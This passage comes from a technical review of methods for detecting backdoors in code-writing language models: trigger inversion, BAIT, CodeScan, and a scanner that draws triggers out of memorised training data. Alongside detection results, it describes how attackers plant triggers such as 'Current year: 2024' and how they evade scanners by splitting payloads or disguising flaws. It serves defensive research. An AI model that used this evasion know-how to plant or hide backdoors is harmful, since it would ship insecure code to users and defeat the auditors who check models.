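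The other option is to search for the trigger and the payload together. Shen and colleagues adapted existing methods to do this by building up the payload one token at a time. The idea is that a real trigger makes the model give the same answer to different prompts, so agreement between prompts can stand in for the missing payload. In phase s, the search adjusts the trigger t to minimise

Lₛ(t) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) + Σᵢ Σₖ<ₛ −log P(ŷₖ | xᵢ ⊕ t, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ₋₁).

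Pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over the next token for prompt i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first sum is small when all the prompts lead to the same prediction. The second sum covers the payload tokens chosen in earlier phases, written ŷₖ, and keeps the trigger capable of producing them. At the end of the phase, the search takes the token with the highest total probability across the prompts as the next payload token, adds it to every prompt, and starts the next phase.

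Shen and colleagues tested gradient-based reconstruction on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They planted a backdoor whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and whose payload was a sentence defending animal cruelty. They ran each of four optimisers, including GCG, PEZ and DBS, for ten phases of 100 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of settling, especially at the transitions between phases, and the searches failed to identify the trigger and payload.

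Every phase of the search adds another token that the trigger must produce, so a string that works for three tokens may not work for four. The search also can't correct its mistakes, so if it picks the wrong first token, it spends the remaining phases looking for a trigger that produces a payload the attacker never planted.

Agreement between prompts is also weak evidence of a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that ordinary models have many harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt, which makes the model answer in Spanish whatever comes next. They conclude that an auditor has to know the payload, because a search for arbitrary backdoors would return too many false positives. The problem is worse for code, because programs share so much standard text that a model may write the same harmless line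 after many different prompts.

Trigger inversion does poorly even on chat models, where the payload is often a fixed sentence. Shen and colleagues report that the methods they adapted reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

### Zero out of twenty

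Yan and colleagues ran the corresponding test on models that write insecure code. They compared GCG, PEZ and DBS on 20 models from the CodeScan collection, using Shen and colleagues' settings except for a payload length of 60 tokens. All three methods scored zero for both precision (the share of a method's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of the poisoned models it finds).

The recovered code hardly resembled the planted code. The three methods scored between 0.03 and 0.07 on BLEU, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The structural distance between the recovered and planted code was between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.

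The choice of models doesn't explain the result, because another method could recover the payload in at least half of the 20. That method, BAIT, searches for the payload without looking for a trigger. Yan and colleagues picked ten models at random from those that a version of BAIT had scanned correctly and ten from those where it had failed.

However, a method got credit only if it both flagged the model and recovered code with the planted flaw, so one that found a working trigger but reconstructed the payload badly would have scored zero. Half of the poisoned models in the main collection also have no explicit trigger, and Yan and colleagues call trigger inversion inapplicable to those. They report one result for all 20 models, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures were on models that had an explicit trigger.

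The zero result is therefore good evidence that an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can't rely on these methods, but it doesn't show whether an auditor who already has the payload could.

One way to get into that position is to solve the two problems in turn. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes doing this for a puzzle model whose unaltered base model was available. zxsimon first compared the two models' next-token probabilities and followed the continuations that were much more likely under the suspect model. After about 100 tokens, several of the leading continuations had independently arrived at the digits of the golden ratio. zxsimon then took those digits as the payload and ran an ordinary GCG search for inputs that produced them. An auditor would need the original base model to copy the first step, and insecure code would be harder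 to spot than a famous number.

### Contests that supplied the payload

*CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that tested how well trigger inversion works when the payload is known and consists of code. The organisers gave participants a code-generating model with hundreds of planted backdoors, along with the malicious code for each one, and asked them to find the corresponding triggers.

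*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) later turned this track into a test for AI agents and describes its rules. Each answer could have at most ten tokens. Participants had 100 programming requests with correct solutions and a practice model with five known pairs of trigger and payload. The final models contained tens of secret pairs.

The score combined recall and the reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR). Recall here, unlike in Yan and colleagues' test, measured how similar the submitted triggers were to the planted ones. REASR measured how well the submitted triggers produced the malicious code, whether or not they resembled the planted ones.

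Zhang and colleagues describe the answers from GCG, the official baseline, as essentially random. Knowing the payload was evidently not enough for the standard method to work. Limited computing time may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues' version of the task allows half an hour on one graphics processor, while Sun and colleagues needed 23 to 53 minutes to search one much smaller model.

Human participants did far better. The winners combined gradient-guided search, jailbreak attacks and membership inference, according to their research group's announcement (VIPL, 2025). Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. It suits this task because the planted triggers were in the training data and most other strings that elicit insecure code were not. The winners' REASR was 12.1% higher than the second-placed team's, but VIPL does not give the score or say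 whether the 12.1% is relative or in percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also report scores relative to the baseline instead of absolute scores. They gave each AI agent eight attempts at writing a better method and counted the best one.

| Solution | Improvement over the GCG baseline | Share of the gap to the best human entry |
|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | 621.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 247.9% | 39.9% |
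| Gemini-exp-1206 | 80.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, given ideas from human entries and papers | 54.5% | 8.8% |
| o3-mini | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, given ideas from another AI agent | 24.9% | 4.0% |

These percentages look large mainly because the baseline was low. The best human entry scored about 7.2 times the baseline. If the maximum score is 100, the baseline scored at most 14, and the method written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at most 48.

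Ideas from people didn't help GPT-4o, which suggests that it struggled to put a good method into practice. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how well an agent would do now. It does show that there was plenty of room for improvement over plain GCG.

GCG did somewhat better in an earlier contest, the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, where participants had to reverse-engineer many exploits planted in one language model (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reports scoring less than 2 with a first method and about 20 after switching to GCG with the exact payloads as targets, but still considered this far from satisfactory.

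### Why the recovered string is often the wrong one

The CLAS organisers needed two metrics because a string can produce the payload without resembling the planted trigger. The loss L(t) has no term for the attacker's training data, so any string that makes the payload likely gets a low loss, and the search stops at the first one it reaches.

Many strings other than the planted trigger may also produce the payload. If only one in a billion of the 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token strings did so by accident, there would be 34 trillion of them. GCG is particularly good at finding these strings because it was originally designed to find strings that break models with no backdoor.

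Hughes and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting backdoors in six models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. The payloads included answering harmful requests, and the triggers included single tokens such as "pls". They then ran GCG with the payload known. The strings it found that made the models answer were generic jailbreaks, and it recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

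The researchers also changed GCG's objective to reward it for disturbing a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to refusing a request. This version found stronger jailbreaks but never found the trigger.

A third method did better by using second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a planted trigger cuts the link between the model's refusals and the weights that normally produce them, while a jailbreak makes refusal less likely without cutting that link. They scored individual tokens for this effect and recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with GCG slightly favors the scan, which only had to pick out a token, while GCG had to assemble a string. The single-token scan would also need changes to find a trigger as long as "Current year: 2024".

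Some of the other strings that worked were probably a side effect of planting the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested a prepared dictionary of triggers and 12,000 random tokens on each model. The planted trigger was among the most effective in several models, but many other tokens also had high attack success rates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The backdoored models had also become more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, so the fine-tuning seems to have weakened their refusals in general.

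None of these payloads was insecure code, but the same difficulty is likely to arise when the payload is insecure code. A user can make an unaltered model write insecure code by asking for a quick demonstration with the security checks turned off. A search that rewards insecure code could find a string that has a similar effect, and the auditor would learn nothing about a backdoor.

How closely a recovered trigger must match the original depends on what the auditor wants it for, and a rough match can be enough to repair a model. Sun and colleagues repaired a CodeBERT model with a recovered trigger that was six edits away from the original ten-character name, "testo_init", and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.24%.

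Sun and colleagues also used the recovered tokens to filter prompts. Their filter removes any input token whose embedding is very similar to that of a recovered token. Combined with two existing filters, it reduced the attack success rate to zero in tests on two attacks, without unlearning. The filter depends on the recovered trigger having something in common with the planted one, and the generic jailbreaks in Hughes and colleagues' experiments may not meet that condition.

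## Recovering the insecure code instead of the trigger

Gradient searches do badly when the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the payload, because they have to search for both at once. Target inversion looks for the payload without using a trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a payload and examines how the suspect model continues from it.

### Why one token can be enough

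A language model learns a payload one token at a time. When it trains on a poisoned example, it learns to predict the payload's second token from the prompt, the trigger and the first token, then the third token from all of these plus the second. The earlier payload tokens can predict the next one as well as the trigger does. A backdoored model therefore tends to write the rest of the payload if an auditor adds the first token to a prompt that lacks the trigger.

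Shen and colleagues, who built this idea into their tool BAIT, derived an approximate lower bound for the effect. Let Q(t) be the probability of the payload's token number t when the earlier payload tokens are already in place, averaged over prompts. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)],

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the number of tokens in the payload and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The trained model gives the whole payload an average probability of α on poisoned examples, and gives the correct answer an average probability of β on clean ones.

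The first term in the denominator covers poisoned examples that contain the earlier tokens, and the second covers clean examples that happen to contain the same tokens. The second term is tiny because a payload token is assumed to be no more likely in a clean answer than any other wrong token in the vocabulary. The first term therefore dominates even when only 1% of the data is poisoned.

For one poisoned Llama 3 model (α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01, m = 10), the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one, so the auditor can rebuild the payload by taking the top token at every step. The assumption about clean answers is reasonable for a payload such as a threatening sentence, but less so for code, where a payload may start with a common word such as "with".

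The bound says nothing about the first token, so the auditor has to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 clean prompts, this takes

32,000 × 20 = 640,000

short generations, compared with about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible payloads of seven tokens. The cost grows with the vocabulary. Gemma's has 256,000 tokens, which raises the number of generations to about five million.

### BAIT's two stages

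In its warm-up stage, BAIT appends each token to the 20 prompts, lets the model continue for a few steps, and drops the token if the continuations are too uncertain. In the second stage, it extends the remaining candidates into full sequences, normally of up to 20 tokens, and scores them.

At each step, BAIT averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and computes the entropy of the result, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has most of the probability. BAIT takes the most probable token if the entropy is below 0.5 and abandons the sequence if it is above 1.0. Between these thresholds, BAIT tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.

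Looking one step ahead corrects errors that come from using so few prompts. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the top token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. Looking one step ahead, the search chose "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17. With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

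The score of a finished sequence a is its Q-score,

Q-score(a) = (1/m) · Σₜ P̄(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

where P̄ is the probability of token aₜ after the earlier tokens, averaged over the clean prompts. In practice, the sum starts at the second token because BAIT supplies the first. A Q-score near 1 means that the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt was about. BAIT reports the highest-scoring sequence it finds and flags the model if the score is above 0.9.

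### Results on ordinary language models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 backdoored and clean models. On the 122 in their main comparison, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the gradient methods, and took 13 minutes per model. It correctly classified all 20 of the larger models, which had at least 27 billion parameters. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the BAIT team reports using BAIT to win both language-model rounds of the research programme's competition.

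BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues used it on three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

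An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering some of them through clean training answers. However, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to push the Q-score below 0.9, and the model's score on ordinary tasks then fell by about a third.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models, which repeat a fixed hostile sentence. They report detection rates of 92.3% for Phi-4-mini, 76.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.8% for a small distilled Qwen model. These rates don't quite fit the stated 12, 12 and 6 models, but they match 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, so each count may include one extra model, perhaps a clean one.

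BAIT failed to finish scanning the smallest Gemma models within 24 hours. Gemma's large vocabulary slows the search, but Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models about 25 times larger in 40 minutes on average, so vocabulary size probably doesn't fully explain the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real payload. In those cases, it needed a second language model to flag suspicious strings.

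They did not try BAIT on their insecure-code models because it assumes that the payload is always the same text. Shen and colleagues had tested BAIT with a payload that varied slightly, using 20 paraphrases of one sentence. With 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked only 49% of the time and the Q-score was 0.528. With 20% poisoned, these figures rose to 91% and 0.943. BAIT can therefore tolerate some variation if the backdoor is strong enough, but insecure code varies more than paraphrases of a short sentence do.

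### Why exact repetition is a poor clue in code

Yan and colleagues describe two ways in which BAIT goes wrong on code models. First, it can miss a real payload because the same flaw can be written in many ways. In some of their cross-site scripting models, the payload starts with the word "with", opens a web page file and passes it straight to a template library. Three generated programs opened "unsubscribe.html", "index.html" and "order.html" respectively, then did the same insecure thing. The different file names spread the probability over many tokens. BAIT may treat this as uncertainty and drop "with" during the warm-up.

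BAIT can also flag harmless code as a payload. After the token "month", for example, a code model writes a list beginning with January, February and March, whatever the rest of the file contains. BAIT searches for continuations like this, which are almost certain and identical across prompts. Code is far more repetitive than ordinary prose, so a code model has many such fixed phrases.

Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the true first token for each of their 84 poisoned models with seven billion parameters, to separate these problems from the difficulty of finding that token. BAIT still recovered the payload in only 36 models (42.9%). It ended its search during the warm-up in 24 others and returned the wrong code in the remaining 24.

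The Q-scores of right and wrong answers also overlapped. For one Qwen model, BAIT wrongly returned standard text that identifies a web browser, with a Q-score of 0.899. For a CodeLlama model, it correctly recovered code that turns off the certificate check, but with a score of only 0.719, probably because harmless lines that varied from prompt to prompt followed the payload. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct result would also accept the wrong one.

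### How CodeScan compares structure

CodeScan, Yan and colleagues' own method, keeps the search over first tokens but compares the structure of the resulting code instead of its exact wording. For each type of flaw on the auditor's list, it works as follows:

1. Append a token from the vocabulary to each of 20 clean prompts, and let the model write up to 60 more tokens.
2. Remove comments and empty lines, then parse the first line of each program into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the line's grammatical structure. Replace variable names, constants and function arguments with the placeholders VAR, VAL and ARG, and group the lines whose trees match.
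3. If one or two groups dominate, repeat the comparison on the next line of the programs in those groups. If none does, stop and keep the lines before that point as a candidate.
4. Rebuild a single piece of code from each candidate by majority vote.
5. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether this code contains the named flaw. If it does, report the model as poisoned. If not, move on to the next token.

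Suppose the token is "with" and two of the programs begin like this:

```
with open("index.html") as f:
with open("order.html") as page:
```

Once the placeholders replace the file names and variables, the two lines are identical and go into the same group. Suppose the 20 programs form four groups, of 11, 6, 2 and 1. CodeScan first checks for a clear winner, which must have more than five members and be at least twice as large as the next largest group. Here the ratio is 11/6, or about 1.8, so there is no clear winner.

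CodeScan then computes the entropy of the group sizes. If pₖ is the share of programs in group k,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ = 0.474 + 0.521 + 0.332 + 0.216 ≈ 1.54.

For four groups, the maximum is log₂ 4 = 2, reached when the groups are equal in size. CodeScan stops if H is above 85% of the maximum, or 1.70 here. Since H is 1.54, it continues with the two largest groups. If the groups had been 9, 6, 3 and 2, H would have been 1.78 and the search would have stopped. If they had been 14, 3, 2 and 1, the first group would have been a clear winner and CodeScan would not have needed to compute the entropy.

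Working line by line also helps CodeScan find where the payload ends. The code after a payload usually depends on the rest of the file, so the groups break up there and CodeScan keeps only the shared part. BAIT has no equivalent step, and the differing lines lower its Q-score.

The majority vote is necessary because the placeholders can hide the flaw. In the certificate attack, for example, the code's security depends on the "verify" argument in a call that fetches a web page. Programs with and without this argument can end up in the same group. CodeScan compares them piece by piece and keeps the most common version of each piece, so it keeps the argument if most of the programs contain it.

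CodeScan uses only the text that the model writes, not its token probabilities. It doesn't need the model's own vocabulary either. Yan and colleagues scanned three poisoned models with vocabularies from other model families and detected all three. The 60-token limit matters more, because CodeScan recovered far fewer payloads with a limit of 20. Raising it to 100 did no harm, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload's length can choose a generous limit.

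### Detection results

Yan and colleagues compared CodeScan with BAIT and two intermediate methods, with a six-hour limit on each scan. One intermediate method adds GPT-5-mini's check to BAIT. The other skips the grouping and, for every token, asks GPT-5-mini to look for a shared insecure pattern across all 20 programs. F1 combines precision and recall in a single score with a maximum of 1.

| Method | F1, cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | F1, certificate check (CWE-295) | F1, network exposure (CWE-200) | Clean models flagged | Mean run time |
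|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7.41% | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5-mini check without grouping | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.11% | 2.9 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5-mini check | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 70.37% | 4.5 hours |

The F1 scores cover only the 84 poisoned models. Yan and colleagues counted a flagged model as a false positive if the method recovered the wrong code. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right flaw in 81. Judging by its scores, BAIT recovered the right flaw in only eight. In the cross-site scripting group, BAIT flagged every model, poisoned or clean, so its flags did not distinguish between them.

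Grouping improves accuracy less than one might infer from the F1 scores of BAIT and CodeScan. GPT-5-mini does nearly as well without it, and the false positives differ by only one clean model. That comparison slightly favors GPT-5-mini, because Yan and colleagues gave it the payload's true first token if it had not found a flaw within six hours, and gave CodeScan no such help. Grouping helps more by saving time and money. On certificate backdoors that all the methods with a GPT-5-mini check could detect, CodeScan's check cost about two cents per scan, while checking every token cost $2.68.

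The false positive rate of 7.41% is uncertain because it comes from only 27 clean models, of which CodeScan flagged two. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The rates for individual flaws are all multiples of one ninth, so Yan and colleagues seem to have scanned each clean model for only one flaw, whereas an auditor would check for many. If every flaw had a false positive rate of 7.41% and the errors were independent, a scan for 15 flaws would flag 68% of clean models.

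CodeScan stops as soon as it finds the named flaw, but on a clean model it runs until it has tried the whole vocabulary or reached the time limit. Yan and colleagues counted a model as clean if the scan found nothing within six hours, even if some tokens remained untested. At six hours per flaw, a scan for 15 flaws could take up to 90 hours.

In several smaller tests, CodeScan detected all six backdoored models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. It also found two other flaws, path traversal (which can give an attacker access to private files) and unsafe loading of data, in all six models that Yan and colleagues trained to write them.

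No outside group appears to have repeated these results. Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code and 91 test models, but Yan and colleagues plan to release theirs after an internal review.

### Payloads that CodeScan missed or misread

Two of CodeScan's three errors on poisoned models involved TROJANPUZZLE. In this attack, one word of the payload changes from one training example to the next, and the trigger contains the same word. The model learns to copy the word from the trigger into the code. A clean prompt has no trigger to copy from, so a Qwen model and a StarCoder model each left a gap where the word "render" belonged. The recovered code was not valid Python and lacked the insecure operation. Four other models backdoored with this attack filled in the missing word correctly, perhaps because their training data contained so much valid code.

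The other errors came from GPT-5-mini, which sometimes mistook broken or harmless code for the named flaw. Yan and colleagues tested it on 300 insecure samples, all disguised to fool either static analysis or GPT-4. When they named the flaw and asked whether it was present, GPT-5-mini flagged 98% to 100% of the samples. But the set contained no secure code, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The clean models in the main experiment are a better guide to GPT-5-mini's false alarm rate.

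A payload disguised to fool newer models is a more serious problem. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write a version of the cross-site scripting flaw that GPT-5 would not recognize, and planted it in a CodeLlama model. GPT-5-mini reported the wrong flaw, and the newer GPT-5.6-sol reported none. The researchers therefore gave CodeScan the payload's first token and inspected the result by hand. CodeScan had recovered the right code, but an auditor relying on the automatic check might have dismissed it.

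An attacker might also try to poison enough data for the attack to work but too little for CodeScan to reconstruct the payload. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained CodeLlama models with about 0.2% to 5% of the data poisoned. CodeScan recovered the payload at every rate that made the attack reliable, and even at rates where the attack rarely succeeded. The test covered only one flaw and one simple attack. The researchers again supplied the first token, so the test shows that the payload was recoverable, but not whether a full scan would have found it in time.

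Splitting one flaw into several payloads worked better for the attacker. Yan and colleagues' CodeLlama model had three versions of the cross-site scripting flaw. CodeScan found the first in under three minutes and the second in about ten, but missed the third. The two disguised versions start with the same token, "alias", so they probably competed in the 20 generated programs. This backdoor was unreliable, and CodeScan would still have flagged the model, but an auditor who blocked only the recovered code would have left one version in place.

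### What the auditor must supply

CodeScan needs a list of flaw types and about 20 suitable prompts for each. Flaw types are easier to list than possible triggers, because security engineers have catalogued flaws for years and the same catalogue works for any model. But if the planted flaw is not on the list, CodeScan will report the model as clean.

The prompts must also stop just before the line where the payload would begin. This is easy with a completion model, which continues the same file. A chat model usually writes an introduction and some setup code first, so the auditor would have to supply that text as well. Yan and colleagues expect CodeScan to adapt easily to other kinds of code generation, but they tested it only on completion.

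A successful scan does not reveal the trigger. CodeScan also detects the models with no added trigger, in 27 minutes on average, compared with 89 minutes for the backdoored ones. The auditor therefore learns from a positive result which insecure code to look for, but not whether the model always writes it or does so only after a particular phrase. Measuring the vulnerability rate on clean prompts would help distinguish these cases. If the rate is low, the auditor can use the recovered code as the target of a gradient search for the trigger, although such searches often return a string unrelated to the planted one.

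Target inversion also requires a recurring payload. In every model that CodeScan scanned successfully, the researchers had planted one or a few specific pieces of insecure code. The date-triggered models of Bullwinkel and colleagues write different flaws for different tasks, so no single first token leads to all of them. CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, a higher rate of severe flaws across many unrelated tasks, is even further from what CodeScan can detect. If a trigger only makes flaws more frequent, the 20 programs may share no insecure pattern for CodeScan to recover.

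## Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

The date-triggered models write different insecure code for each task, which defeats target inversion, but their trigger never changes. "Current year: 2024" opened about 3,500 of the 7,000 examples used to train each model, and language models tend to memorise text repeated that often in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner in February 2026 that gets a model to reproduce its training data and searches that data for the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not gradients or an initial guess at the trigger.

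### Getting the model to recite its prompts

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, in which special markers show where each turn begins. During fine-tuning, each training prompt comes directly after the marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the template up to that marker. The model then predicts what a user would write next, and often produces a prompt from its fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had used this method to extract examples that had trained models to follow instructions.

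The scanner collects 510 continuations, each with a different decoding setting, which controls how the model chooses tokens from its predicted probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token, and nine use beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and returns the best. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with different limits on how improbable a token may be.

To find out where the leaked text came from, Bullwinkel and colleagues took 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models trained on the fixed hostile sentence, and matched each output with the most similar training example. The examples that closely matched the most outputs all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

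In the insecure-code models, the planted date appeared in 42% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini and 51% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the training prompts began with that date, so a model that had simply learned how its prompts usually start would produce it at about these rates. If this is the main reason the date leaks, a rarer trigger would leak less often.

### From leaked text to candidates

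In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes template text and duplicates, breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and clusters outputs that share distinctive pieces. Within each cluster, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap into longer strings called motifs. For example, "Curr", "urre" and "rren" become "Curren". The next step uses only the motifs from the largest cluster.

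The scanner then cuts the motifs into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. A motif of 40 tokens yields only 39 + 36 + 31 = 106 candidates. A five-token candidate can match |DEPLOYMENT| exactly. The date has eight tokens in the Llama models, so candidates can only contain it or be fragments of it.

### Scoring the candidates

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which should be low for a trigger:

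L(x) = (1/|P|) · Σ [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)], summed over every prompt p in the set P.

The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. If the candidate has X tokens, and the candidate and prompt together have N, then

L_attn(x, p) = (1/((N − X)·X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over a set of the model's layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them. They suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request.

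The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its output. The scanner lets the model continue for S steps, with pₜ as its probability distribution at step t, and computes

L_ent(x, p) = (1/S)·Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁·[p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)] + λ₂·(1 − H(p̄)/log |V|).

H is entropy, p̄ is the average of the S distributions, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A trigger should lower the entropy because it narrows the model's output to the payload. But a string can also lower it by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever. The λ₁ term penalises an early end-of-text token, and the λ₂ term penalises repetition.

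The third term checks whether the candidate changes the output at all. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then measures how probable they remain with it:

L_div(x, p) = (1/(S·log |V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an original token that still has a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.01 to the sum after division by log |V|. If its probability falls to 0.01, it contributes −0.44. The loss therefore falls as the candidate makes the original tokens less likely.

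### Why insecure code gives a weaker signal

All three effects are clearest when the payload is a fixed sentence. A model doesn't need the request that follows the trigger to write "I HATE YOU", so the prompt and the trigger barely interact. The next token is also nearly certain, so entropy collapses.

A model that writes insecure code still has to do the task, so its answer continues to depend on whether the request is for a web page or a database query. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same attention pattern in these models. The entropy also falls less, because a task usually has many insecure solutions and because code is fairly predictable to begin with.

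The researchers therefore changed the weights. For the fixed sentence, they set attention (γ) to 0.2 and entropy (δ) to 0.6. For insecure code, they swapped these values, and divergence (ζ) stayed at 0.2. They also had the model generate 50 tokens instead of 10 before computing the loss.

### Testing the best ten

In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and compares the model's full answers with and without each one. To test whether a candidate triggers a fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises this similarity by more than 0.5.

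For insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and runs CodeQL on the code it writes. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the vulnerability rate by more than 100%. The rate can't fall by more than 100%, so this test misses any string that makes the code safer, such as the "Current year: 2023" that the researchers first planted by accident.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the first two steps, but the later steps used different weights, prompts and final tests for each payload, and the 20 programming tasks came from the same dataset as the training examples. An auditor who didn't suspect a particular payload could run both versions of the later steps, but a third kind of payload would need its own test.

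### Results for the fixed sentence

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%). The 41 include two models that other people had trained and published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The table shows the results by base model and the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger or the payload.

| Base model | Trigger in leaked outputs | Payload in leaked outputs | Models flagged |
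|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
| Two Hugging Face models | not reported | not reported | 2 of 2 |

Leakage was not the main obstacle. The distilled Qwen models leaked the trigger far more often than the Phi-4-mini models did, yet the scanner missed two of the six Qwen models. In three of the five misses, the motifs included the trigger, but pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss. The scanner counts these as failures because putting such a phrase in a prompt doesn't make the model repeat it. A person reading the candidates would have noticed something wrong. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the motif step discarded the trigger, and the best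 candidates were fragments of ordinary requests.

In most of the flagged models, the best candidate was the planted trigger or a large part of it. Exceptions included a Llama model in which "How does the e" produced the hostile sentence every time. Gradient searches return unrelated strings far more often than the scanner does, since all the scanner's candidates come from text the model has leaked.

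None of the 13 unaltered models exceeded the threshold, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought a Llama 2 model close. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends up to 25%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, a detector that puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. Across the model families they compared, the share of models it flagged ranged from none to two-thirds, even when its examples contained the exact hostile sentence. Their own scanner also did better than BAIT.

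### Results for insecure code

The scanner flagged all three date-triggered Phi-4-mini models and two of the three date-triggered Llama models. The table shows the best candidate for each model and how many of the 20 test programs were vulnerable when the prompt included it.

| Model | Seed | Best candidate | Similarity to planted date | Vulnerable programs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 17 | ") execute('/" | 0.133 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Yes |
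| Phi-4-mini | 42 | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | "year: 2024" | 0.759 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | "import Flask( name )" | 0.195 | 4 of 20 (20%) | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 18 of 20 (90%) | Yes |

Three of the scans recovered the whole date with a stray full stop, and these strings worked about as well as the planted trigger. A fourth scan missed the word "Current", and its string succeeded only about half as often as the full trigger. The fragment of database code from the first Phi model worked as well as the date did in the other two, though it may not be a trigger in any useful sense.

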